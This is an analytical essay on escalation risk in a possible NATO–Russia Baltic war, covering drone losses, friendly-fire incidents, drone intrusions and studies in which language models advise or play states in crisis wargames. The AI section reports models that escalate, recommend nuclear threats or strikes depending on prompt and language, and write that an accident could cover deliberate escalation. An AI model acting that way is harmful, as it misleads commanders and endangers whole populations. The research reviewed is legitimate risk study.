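The claim that automation forces early commitment is most convincing for the first hour. Machines could kill Russian soldiers before any minister knew of the attack, which would be hard to undo. How much that matters depends on what triggers the machines to fire. If they fire only at armed vehicles that have crossed the river, Russia has made the first commitment, and an infantry platoon at the same spot would have fired too. If they fire at a column still in Russia, or because a sensor in another country reported one, the software settings have determined a response that the governments meant to discuss first.

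The opposite claim, that uncrewed defences would hold off an attack while leaders talked, is true only if those defences can fight successfully for several days. Judging by its record, the Council could meet on the first day but might need a week to reach a decision if an important ally objected. The IISS game gives some support to the idea that a defence could last three days, though much of that defence relied on soldiers, artillery and swamps. If a defensive zone ran out of drones on the second day, leaders would be worse off than without it, because they would have relied on it and sent reinforcements later.

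Delay helps whichever side already holds the ground. In the German game, every hour of discussion helped the Russians, who were laying mines and pouring concrete on Lithuanian land. If a zone had stopped them at the border, they would have lost vehicles during those hours and NATO would have had time to move troops. This is a good argument for fighting early and close to the border, and so for granting some authority in advance.

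However, no amount of delay would have changed the American refusal, because extra time doesn't make unwilling leaders fight. The zone helps governments that are willing to act but need time to organise, such as one waiting for parliament or for a brigade to cross Poland.

The German game also raised a problem that deciding faster or slower would not solve. Russia sent trucks through its corridor, supposedly loaded with food and medicine, with the Russian Red Cross on board and television crews filming. Suppose such a convoy drove up to the uncrewed zone ahead of the tanks. If the machines attacked it, Russia would have pictures of dead aid workers by the next morning, and allies already looking for a reason to stay out would have one. If the machines let it through, the tanks could follow close behind. A Lithuanian officer would have to decide which trucks to stop, and with what force, in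 the few minutes before they reached the next village.

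## How people react when machines are lost or fire by mistake

Fighting on that road will destroy machines and may kill people nobody meant to kill, whichever trucks the officer stops. The number of attacks that follow depends partly on the drones' rules for returning fire and partly on how officers and ministers respond when they hear that a drone is lost or a missile has hit the wrong aircraft.

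### A lost Predator and a dead crew

In the cleanest experiment, *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan a response to the same provocation. The scenario used fictional countries, and in it a state called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

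None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three teams with a dead crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike anyway, the chance that they would be the three with a dead crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, though seven teams are far too few to measure the size of the effect.

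In the discussions, players who had lost a Predator drone made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation, and they proposed protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force. One team wanted fighter jets to escort future drone flights, which would put pilots where Katunia was likely to fire next.

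Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar story to 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Officers therefore seem to regard a drone as a different kind of loss, even when nobody dies in either case.

These experiments involved Americans who had lost one unarmed drone in a peacetime crisis, and nobody played Katunia. The drone had a remote pilot. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, notes that the findings do not show how automation affects risk-taking more broadly.

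Real cases give the theory some support. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had denied that the drone was its own, and it could hardly deny a jet and a dead pilot.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth about $130 million. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if somebody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But the loss of the drone almost led to air strikes, which Trump said he called off minutes beforehand after hearing that they might kill about 150 people. Even the loss of a crew does not always lead to a strike. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, President Nixon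 sent a large fleet but never attacked.

### How RAND's game got out of hand

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, reports a wargame in which a crisis ran for longer and machine losses did not keep it calm. The game was set in a future East Asian conflict between China and the United States with its allies. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, gives a move-by-move account.

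China left many battlefield decisions to AI, including a central decision-support system called Laoshi, but much of its equipment still had crews. Japan and the United States kept people in charge of decisions and put more uncrewed machines in the field. Early on, the allies held an exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, and set their ships' missile defences to operate without human approval. China simply watched. The crisis then went as follows:

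1. On its AI's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
2. China switched to unrestricted submarine operations and sank a Japanese cargo ship that had no crew.
3. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down uncrewed aircraft among them.
4. The allies decided that they had put up with enough and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths.
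5. China fired missiles at the allied fleets near the islands, with some damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

China may have thought attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. That was perhaps true of each attack alone, but together they led the allies to kill a crew. Lin-Greenberg's drone teams lost only one aircraft, but he allows that repeated losses could bring a harsher response if they weakened a state's ability to operate. He expects states with small drone fleets to reach that point sooner.

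RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, speed seems to have mattered less than the allies' confusion about the blockade and China's readiness to attack uncrewed targets. People also seem to have made the decision to sink the submarine. Both explanations could be true, but slowing the machines down would do less to address the causes in the second.

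RAND also inferred that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. This is plausible, but it rests heavily on one game that RAND itself called exploratory. Other players might have let the cargo ship go, and nobody can tell from a single game what players would have done if the ship had had a crew. The game also took place at sea, where the allied fleets could end the fight by sailing out of range, an option Estonia doesn't have.

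The Foundation argues that the restrained arrangement also had a drawback, because it left Japan and the United States reacting while China chose when to escalate. A NATO commander might accept that in a dispute over a cargo ship, but would find it much harder to accept if Russian tanks were approaching Narva.

### The airliner that the crew saw diving

When a weapon kills the wrong people, the reaction depends partly on who seems to have made the mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly, and its recordings show the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew had linked the plane to a military code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar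 Abbas, and some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, and the crew shot it down on his order, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's investigators blamed stress and the crew's tendency to interpret what they saw as the attack they expected. The captain of another American ship, USS *Sides*, had watched the same aircraft and judged it harmless. Having a human in the loop therefore didn't protect the airliner, though it probably would have if the decision had been made on the *Sides*. An automatic rule that only checked altitude would have spared the airliner, but a rule that relied on the military code might have killed everyone on board without any human error in the last minutes.

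The Pentagon first said that the plane had been descending and was outside its air corridor. Both claims were wrong, and the Pentagon took almost seven weeks to publish the investigation that corrected them. Iranian leaders called the attack deliberate, but Iran took its case to the United Nations and the International Court of Justice and did not openly retaliate. About two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision by convincing Tehran that Washington was about to join the war fully. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

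A nuclear-armed state might not react as Iran did. Iran had been fighting Iraq for almost eight years and had little prospect of winning a war against the US Navy as well. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 American sailors, but Washington, which was leaning towards Iraq at the time, accepted that it was an error. Both attacks were apparently mistakes. Governments seem to believe in an accident more readily when they already have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever caused it, and NATO and Russia would have no such reason during a war.

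### Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery was working without its full communications equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the crew had trained more to recognise threats than to spot false alarms.

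Within days, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. This is about as close as the historical record comes to a machine provoking return fire by mistake, and it went no further because the radar and the jet belonged to the same armed forces.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook his jet for a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers to readiness without intending to fire, but they fired because the system was in automatic mode.

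Part of the problem was that real targets were rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine engagements of Iraqi missiles. If software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. Over Estonia, hostile objects would be much more common, which would reduce the share of false alarms. But there would also be thousands of small friendly drones, many without equipment to identify themselves.

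Britain stayed in the war and the United States kept using Patriot. These cases therefore help estimate how often air defences might err, but are little help in predicting how an enemy would react. Modern evidence is thin even on how often such errors might occur. Samotin (2026), introducing a survey experiment on automation bias (relying too heavily on a computer's recommendation), writes that evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI remains limited.

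### Drones over NATO territory

NATO governments have had more practice at reacting to other people's machines. The table shows five uncrewed intrusions.

| Intrusion | First response | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| A drone carrying explosives, Lithuania, July 2025 | Soldiers found it after four days | Lithuania asked NATO for more air defences within days |
| About 20 drones, Poland, September 2025 | Allied jets shot down several the same night | The allies consulted the same day and announced reinforcements two days later |
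| One drone, Romania, September 2025 | Two jets tracked it but held fire | Romania summoned the Russian ambassador the next day |
| Smugglers' balloons from Belarus, Lithuania, October 2025 | Vilnius airport closed repeatedly | Lithuania closed its border with Belarus after about three weeks |
| A drone carrying explosives, Leipzig, August 2026 | A robot removed the detonator | Berlin blamed Russia about four weeks later |

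No government used force against Russia or Belarus in response to any of these incidents. The Romanian pilots had permission to shoot but held fire because they worried about people on the ground, and the drone left after about 50 minutes. Their caution was reasonable, since a house in the Polish village of Wyryki had lost its roof three nights earlier, probably to a missile that a Polish jet had fired at a drone.

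The balloons are the closest of these cases to RAND's game. They carried cigarettes and hurt nobody, and Lithuania might have tolerated a few of them. But after they forced the airport to close several times, Lithuania closed the border, and Belarus then stopped Lithuanian lorries from leaving. The dispute grew without anyone being killed, though it stayed well short of fighting.

The attempted attack at Leipzig/Halle airport came closest to killing people. Mint's *German police defuse explosive laden drone at Leipzig/Halle Airport, probe foreign involvement* reports that an employee spotted an armed drone near a runway, close to parked Ukrainian cargo planes. Both runways closed, forcing a cargo plane to break off its landing. The plane then hit an unidentified object, possibly a second drone, and diverted to Hanover with minor damage. The Week's *Leipzig drone explosives* reports that the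 armed drone was custom-made and apparently got past the airport's drone defences.

Leipzig airport is also a base for a NATO airlift programme that supplies troops on the eastern flank (AP, *What to know as Germany investigates an explosive drone*, 2026). Federal prosecutors took over the investigation within two days and called the incident a serious attack on Germany's transport infrastructure. German officials did not publicly blame Russia until 1 September (Euronews, *Russia behind Leipzig airport drone 'attack,' Berlin says*, 2026). Wadephul, the German foreign minister, said the incident fitted a wider pattern of Russian operations in Europe (CNA, *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport*, 2026). In May, Putin had denied that Russia was running any sabotage campaign in Europe.

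The German government could take four weeks because the bomb had not gone off. If it had killed a Ukrainian crew and German ground staff, the public would have demanded an answer much sooner, probably before investigators had one.

Governments also seem readier to fire at drones than at pilots. Allied jets shot down several of the drones over Poland, but NATO pilots only escorted out the crewed Russian fighters that entered Estonian airspace nine days later. The circumstances differed, since the fighters stayed over the sea and NATO saw no immediate threat. The contrast is still consistent with another wargame, reported by Lin-Greenberg, in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone because they expected little retaliation.

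### Fewer reprisals but more incidents

The low stakes of losing a machine thus make a government less likely to retaliate, but they also make both sides readier to take the risks that lead to losses. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) expects drones to make conflict more frequent but less likely to widen. At an event that Boston University reported under the same title, he called the greater willingness to use force a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they bear less of the consequences.

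Whether the overall danger rises or falls depends on how many incidents there are and how likely each one is to escalate. Suppose crewed aircraft cause ten incidents a year on a tense border, and each has a 5 per cent chance of starting a wider fight. The chance of at least one wider fight in the year is about 40 per cent. Now suppose drones replace the aircraft and the risk per incident falls to 1 per cent. The yearly chance is then 26 per cent with 30 incidents and 45 per cent with 60. It matches the chance with crewed aircraft at about 51 incidents, roughly five times as many as before.

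These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The number of incidents does seem to be rising. The Week cites a count of 166 drone sightings at 15 German airports in the first half of 2026, up from 101 a year earlier, though hobbyists may account for many of them. The calculation also assumes that the risk per incident stays the same, but RAND's game and Lithuania's experience with balloons suggest that people lose patience as incidents accumulate.

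Research on autonomous weapons gives only partial support to the idea that they tempt governments into war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a 2023 dissertation that RAND published in 2026, uses a mathematical model to suggest that they could do so by improving the chance of victory, making war cheaper or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. The dissertation also tested Russian public opinion and found that robotic technology made no significant difference to support for a military intervention. This is limited evidence about how Putin would decide, because public opinion may be a weak constraint on the Kremlin.

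In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied weapons' level of autonomy in three survey experiments with Americans and asked about support for using force and about blame when a mistake kills civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) tested opinion in several countries, because earlier experiments had relied almost entirely on Americans and often used terrorists as the target. For escalation between NATO and Russia, it would be more useful to know how officers react when an enemy's autonomous weapon kills their own people and the enemy calls it a malfunction.

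### From a crisis to open war

In open war, Lin-Greenberg's main result probably weakens. His players had little need to destroy Katunia's missile site, because America could manage without one Predator. If Russia destroyed most of the drones in NATO's uncrewed zone, it would open a road to Tallinn. NATO commanders would then want to hit the Russian jammers, launchers and drone pilots responsible, even if no allied soldier had died and nobody was angry. The political part of the effect could last longer, because a government in Lisbon or Rome that has lost only machines will face fewer demands for revenge than one that has lost soldiers.

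Human casualties are also hard to avoid in a fight between machines. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) used a tabletop game to pit American against Russian forces with remotely operated and autonomous vehicles. According to *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2021), the RAND researchers found that an enemy can disable the robots by knocking out the crewed vehicles that control them. Both armies in Ukraine already hunt drone pilots for the same reason. Greater autonomy would remove some of those human targets, but it would also reduce human supervision.

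The findings about mistakes apply much better to a NATO–Russia war, since the *Vincennes* and Patriot crews were already at war. They had minutes at most, expected an attack, and misread a signal or trusted a wrong one. Officers in the Baltic would face the same pressures with far more objects on their screens. Berlin's slow, careful attribution is less relevant because it happened in peacetime. A Russian commander whose troops had just died in an unexplained strike would be unlikely to wait four weeks for a forensic report.

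People can choose to hold back, as Trump did in 2019, but the other side has to notice. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, argues that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat an enemy's pause as a chance to attack. Laird contributed to the RAND report, and his argument is not based on observing such weapons. If he is right, NATO's drones might attack a column that Moscow had halted to invite talks, because a stationary column is easier to hit.

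## Whether AI advisers push commanders towards escalation

If Moscow halted a column to invite talks, a staff officer at a NATO headquarters might give the night's reports to a large language model and ask why the column had stopped. The answer could reach a general as one line in a briefing, with no sign that software had written it. In simulated crises, such models have often recommended escalation, and sometimes nuclear strikes. But their recommendations vary greatly with the instructions, the rules of the simulation and even the language in which the question is asked.

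### How a language model could reach a decision

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical officer at the US military's European Command who gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The model could also summarise intelligence, predict the enemy's next move or rank options the staff has drafted.

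An AI adviser can do harm when it summarises, forecasts or lists options, even if it recommends nothing rash. If its summary omits that the crews of a Russian column had climbed out of their vehicles, the column looks more threatening than it is. A confident forecast of an attack gives a commander a reason to shoot first. A commander with twenty minutes to decide will probably choose from the options already listed, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

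The software that guides drones is separate from the language models that advise commanders. An army could have a very cautious language model at headquarters and still have drones that attack tractors by mistake, so the experiments below do not measure how often drones will hit the wrong target.

When NATO's military headquarters announced its purchase of Maven in April 2025, it listed language models among the system's uses of AI. The French army has a language model for staff work, Berthier, and American forces reportedly used Claude with Maven against Iran. Since December 2025 the Pentagon has offered its staff commercial models through a site called GenAI.mil. These accounts describe targeting and staff work, and none mentions a commander asking a model whether to widen a war.

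*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2025 article in the US Army's *Military Review* for the claim that Moscow is experimenting with AI decision support in its command structures. AI decision support could mean many kinds of software, so this doesn't establish that Russian staffs consult language models. Russia, the United States, Britain and France have all said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). These pledges don't cover who or what writes the briefings for those decisions.

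### The first wargames, and one changed instruction

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, running each one ten times from each of three starting points (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack). Every day each country chose from 27 actions, each with an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

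Elbaum and Panter report that all five models escalated at the start and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The jumps were sudden and unpredictable. The worst model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers rated highly.

That study had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 100 national security experts with players simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both groups played the same two-move crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers made them write out a discussion among the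 players or simply asked what the team would do. In the written discussions, the players barely responded to each other, which matters because a real staff rejects bad ideas partly by arguing about them.

All of these models are now out of date. In 2025, Elbaum and Panter reused the 14-day game to see whether a user without technical training could reduce escalation. They ran only the calm starting point, with one small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to escalate quickly because it had little safety training. They played ten games for each change they tested.

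The original instructions to each country ran to about 1,800 words. In one version the researchers added fewer than 50, telling the model to write down privately, before it chose any actions, its thoughts on de-escalation strategies that would reduce risk. This lowered the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76. Other changes had smaller effects:

| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
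|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8 per cent |
| Ask for thoughts on balancing aims against unwanted enemy reactions | 4.61 | 28 per cent |
| Make the model's word choice less random | 3.96 | 38 per cent |
| Make it almost fixed | 3.33 | 48 per cent |
| Ask for thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57 per cent |

The countries still escalated, but much less, when the model had to write about de-escalation before acting. On the last day, their average escalation score was 6.5 with this instruction and 11.1 without it. Telling the model what scholars know about escalation hardly helped.

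Nuclear attacks disappeared, but they were already rare. The unchanged game averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country, or about six across ten games with eight countries. Each nuclear action scores 60 points, so over 14 days they account for roughly 0.3 of the 6.37 points, if that figure is a daily average. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer shows of force and fewer ordinary attacks.

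Elbaum and Panter's experiment is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. It used only one model. It also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. NATO would want an adviser that avoids needless escalation and still helps to hold Narva, but it could not use this score to distinguish such an adviser from one that recommends surrender. An instruction that takes a minute to write is also easy to leave out, or to replace with one that stresses the danger of looking weak.

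### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three much newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action an escalation score, but the models saw only written descriptions.

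At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and all-out nuclear war happened three times. The opponent reduced its own level of escalation after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from signalling to actual use.

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most between games. Without a deadline, it was usually restrained, used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four games against other models. In games with a fixed last turn, it used them every time and won six of eight. This would matter in the Baltic, where staffs would face real deadlines and an officer might well tell a model that NATO has 48 hours before Russian troops finish digging in.

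However, the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, both leaders were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant the end of the regime. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, but he thinks GPT-5.2 behaved consistently enough across the scenarios to make time pressure the likelier cause.

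The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. A threat against the enemy's cities had its full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". This is less surprising because conceding lost territory and deaths did not affect the score, whereas a real president may give up a bridgehead to save a capital.

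The game's rule on accidents fits the Baltic case better. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side responsible learned that this was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way. In one, it had ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but the opponent saw an attack on its cities. Gemini ordered the third all-out war deliberately. The accidents show that a plan for limited strikes is of little use if it leaves no margin for error. Models also wrote that an accident could serve as cover for deliberate escalation, and human leaders would presumably be tempted to use one that way too.

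### Asking the same question twice

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions rather than having them play a game, where one early choice can shape the next thirty turns. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put real countries in the role of the state that has to act. In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

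The share of escalation answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in ten on a question, and ten officers put it to the model separately, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them will be advised to make the threat. An officer who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommends one.

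How often the models recommended nuclear options depended more on which country they advised than on pressure in the prompt's wording. They did so in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. When the prompt also said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose significantly for only three models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points.

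An earlier study led by Jensen found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, but it used older models and measured escalation in general. If a NATO staff asked a model to predict Russia's actions, the forecast might reflect Russian doctrine or simply what people have written about Russia. Jensen and colleagues cannot say whether doctrine or such writing explains the differences they found between countries, though some of the models' answers did draw on real policy, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

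The language of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of country. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional state in the last round of a board game. Only that state had nuclear weapons, and launching them always won. He varied how well the state was doing and posed each case 30 times in each of four languages. Five of the models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

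The other models did not. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the French or Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 53 per cent of English runs and all of the French ones. NATO's official languages are English and French, so two officers using the same model could get opposite advice if they used different languages. Touchent did not test Russian.

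He also found that a seemingly harmless instruction can have a large effect. Telling Claude Sonnet to reason only in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, although the prompt was already in English. When it was told to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, the rate was 37 per cent.

### One model, four results

AI advisers from the same company can differ sharply in how readily they recommend escalation. When the two sides in Touchent's game were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Even the same model can produce very different results in different studies, as GPT-5.2 did in three of these.

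| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17 per cent of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for up to 12 to 20 turns | Every game |
| Touchent, in English | Give advice once, when a launch guarantees victory | Every run |
| Jensen and colleagues | Give advice once in a written crisis | Under 2 per cent of answers |

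The rates are not strictly comparable, since a long game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. But differences this large must come mostly from the tests. GPT-5.2 almost always launched when launching carried no penalty and was certain to win, and almost never when the scenario resembled an actual crisis. Russia can retaliate, so Jensen and colleagues' questions more closely match the problem a NATO staff would face. Their results are the most reassuring on nuclear use, but less reassuring on nuclear threats.

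The options offered to a model also affect the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to propose combinations such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A real staff can also wait an hour, ask for another satellite pass or call Moscow, but most of these tests don't score such actions.

The referee can also affect a game's results. In the 14-day game, a language model also wrote the daily summary of how the world had changed, and every country then reacted to it. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested AI referees on 378 actions from nine games unrelated to war. Each referee ruled twice on the same actions with the same dice rolls. Between 3 and 6 per cent of outcomes changed when the referee could only adjust a figure from a rulebook, and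 14 to 16 per cent changed when it judged freely. The results of studies that use ten or twenty games and a free AI referee may therefore reflect inconsistent rulings as well as the players' choices. Payne used fixed formulas, which avoid this problem but build his own assumptions about war into every result.

Some models in the 2025 and 2026 studies readily recommended nuclear threats. None of the studies compared models with officers facing the same decisions, so they don't show whether those models recommend such threats more often than a human staff would.

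### Whether officers would follow the advice

Critics of these studies can fairly say that a model playing a president in a text game, with no country to lose and no general to object to its plan, is nothing like a model advising a trained staff. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The objection is convincing against his game and the 14-day one, but weaker against Touchent's and Jensen's tests, in which researchers asked models for recommendations, as an officer would. Advice can also change a decision without replacing the person who makes it, so much depends on how readily officers defer to software.

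In a 2024 paper, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Russia, responded to advice from AI. Participants looked at an aircraft for ten seconds or less and judged from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to defer to it wrongly. Those with almost none tended to distrust it, and those who knew most were better at judging when to follow its advice.

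Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier sample. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it and switched to a wrong answer in about 8 per cent of trials, against about 18 per cent for the civilians, according to adjusted estimates. Across all trials, including those in which the advice was right, the figures were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent.

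Both groups also failed to switch to a correct answer in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues read as distrust of good advice. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. But distrust can be dangerous. The *Vincennes* crew shot down the airliner after disregarding correct data from their own system.

Suppose a model gives an unjustified recommendation to escalate five times in the first days of a war. If officers accept 8 per cent of such recommendations, the chance that they accept at least one is 34 per cent. At 18 per cent, it is 63 per cent. A second officer who caught nine in ten of the accepted errors would reduce these figures to about 4 and 9 per cent, which supports the critics' point that a staff is safer than one person. But she would probably make the same mistake if she had only a summary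 from the same model.

The cadets may also have had an easier job than a NATO staff would, because they could check the AI against a picture and wing shapes have a right answer. A staff would have no picture to show whether a halted column means that Moscow wants to talk. The cadets were also offered bonus marks for taking part in the survey, and no lives were at stake. Senior officers might be harder to sway because of their decades of experience, or easier to sway because of exhaustion and fear, but nobody has tested this.

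The cadets deferred more when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of those trials, compared with 4.6 per cent when the adviser was still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Deferring to a tested adviser is sensible if the tests measured accuracy, but tests can't easily measure the accuracy of advice on escalation, because experts disagree about the right answer. Officers might trust a model's judgement on whether Russia is bluffing because it has passed hundreds of tests on summarising documents.

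Staff can also defer to an AI system because their commanders' policy requires it. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the officers were following policy, and training them to be more sceptical would have changed little. A language model's advice could be followed for the same reason if a NATO headquarters ordered its staff to act on the top-ranked option unless they could show within five minutes that it was mistaken.

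## Whether strikes on Kaliningrad could lead to nuclear use

The top-ranked option might be an early strike on the Russian missiles in Kaliningrad, which threaten the ports and airfields NATO needs for reinforcements. NATO's reported plan already includes attacks on command posts and air defences in Kaliningrad and Belarus and near St Petersburg. NATO would use conventional weapons, but the targets are close to parts of Russia's nuclear forces.

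Grynkewich told Defence24 that NATO has "plans prepared" for Kaliningrad. Origo's *A NATO már Szentpétervár és Kalinyingrád elleni csapásokkal számol* (2026) reports that in August the German newspaper Bild described a plan to knock out the missile systems there with drones and missiles. But the target list is secret. UA.News' *NATO Has Developed a Victory Plan in Case of a Russian Attack* reports that NATO finished a classified version of Grynkewich's theory of victory three months before his speech. Outsiders therefore can't tell which nuclear systems NATO intends to spare.

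### Posen's argument

In 1982 the American political scientist Barry Posen explained how a conventional war could become nuclear even if neither side wanted it to. The US Navy planned to send submarines and aircraft carriers towards the Kola Peninsula in the Soviet Arctic, partly to keep Soviet attack submarines out of the Atlantic. Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles hid in the same waters. American crews often could not have distinguished them from attack submarines, so a campaign to protect convoys could also have destroyed part of Moscow's ability to retaliate.

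Soviet leaders would have seen their nuclear forces shrink without knowing whether this was a side effect or the start of an attempt to disarm them. They might have raised the alert level of their remaining missiles, given local commanders more authority, or used a few nuclear weapons while they still had them. American leaders could have mistaken any of these steps for preparations to attack.

Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* also examined the air war in Central Europe. NATO planned to destroy Soviet air defences to clear a path for its aircraft, but those defences also protected the Soviet Union from nuclear bombers. If a radar loses power, officers in Moscow may wrongly believe that a missile has destroyed it.

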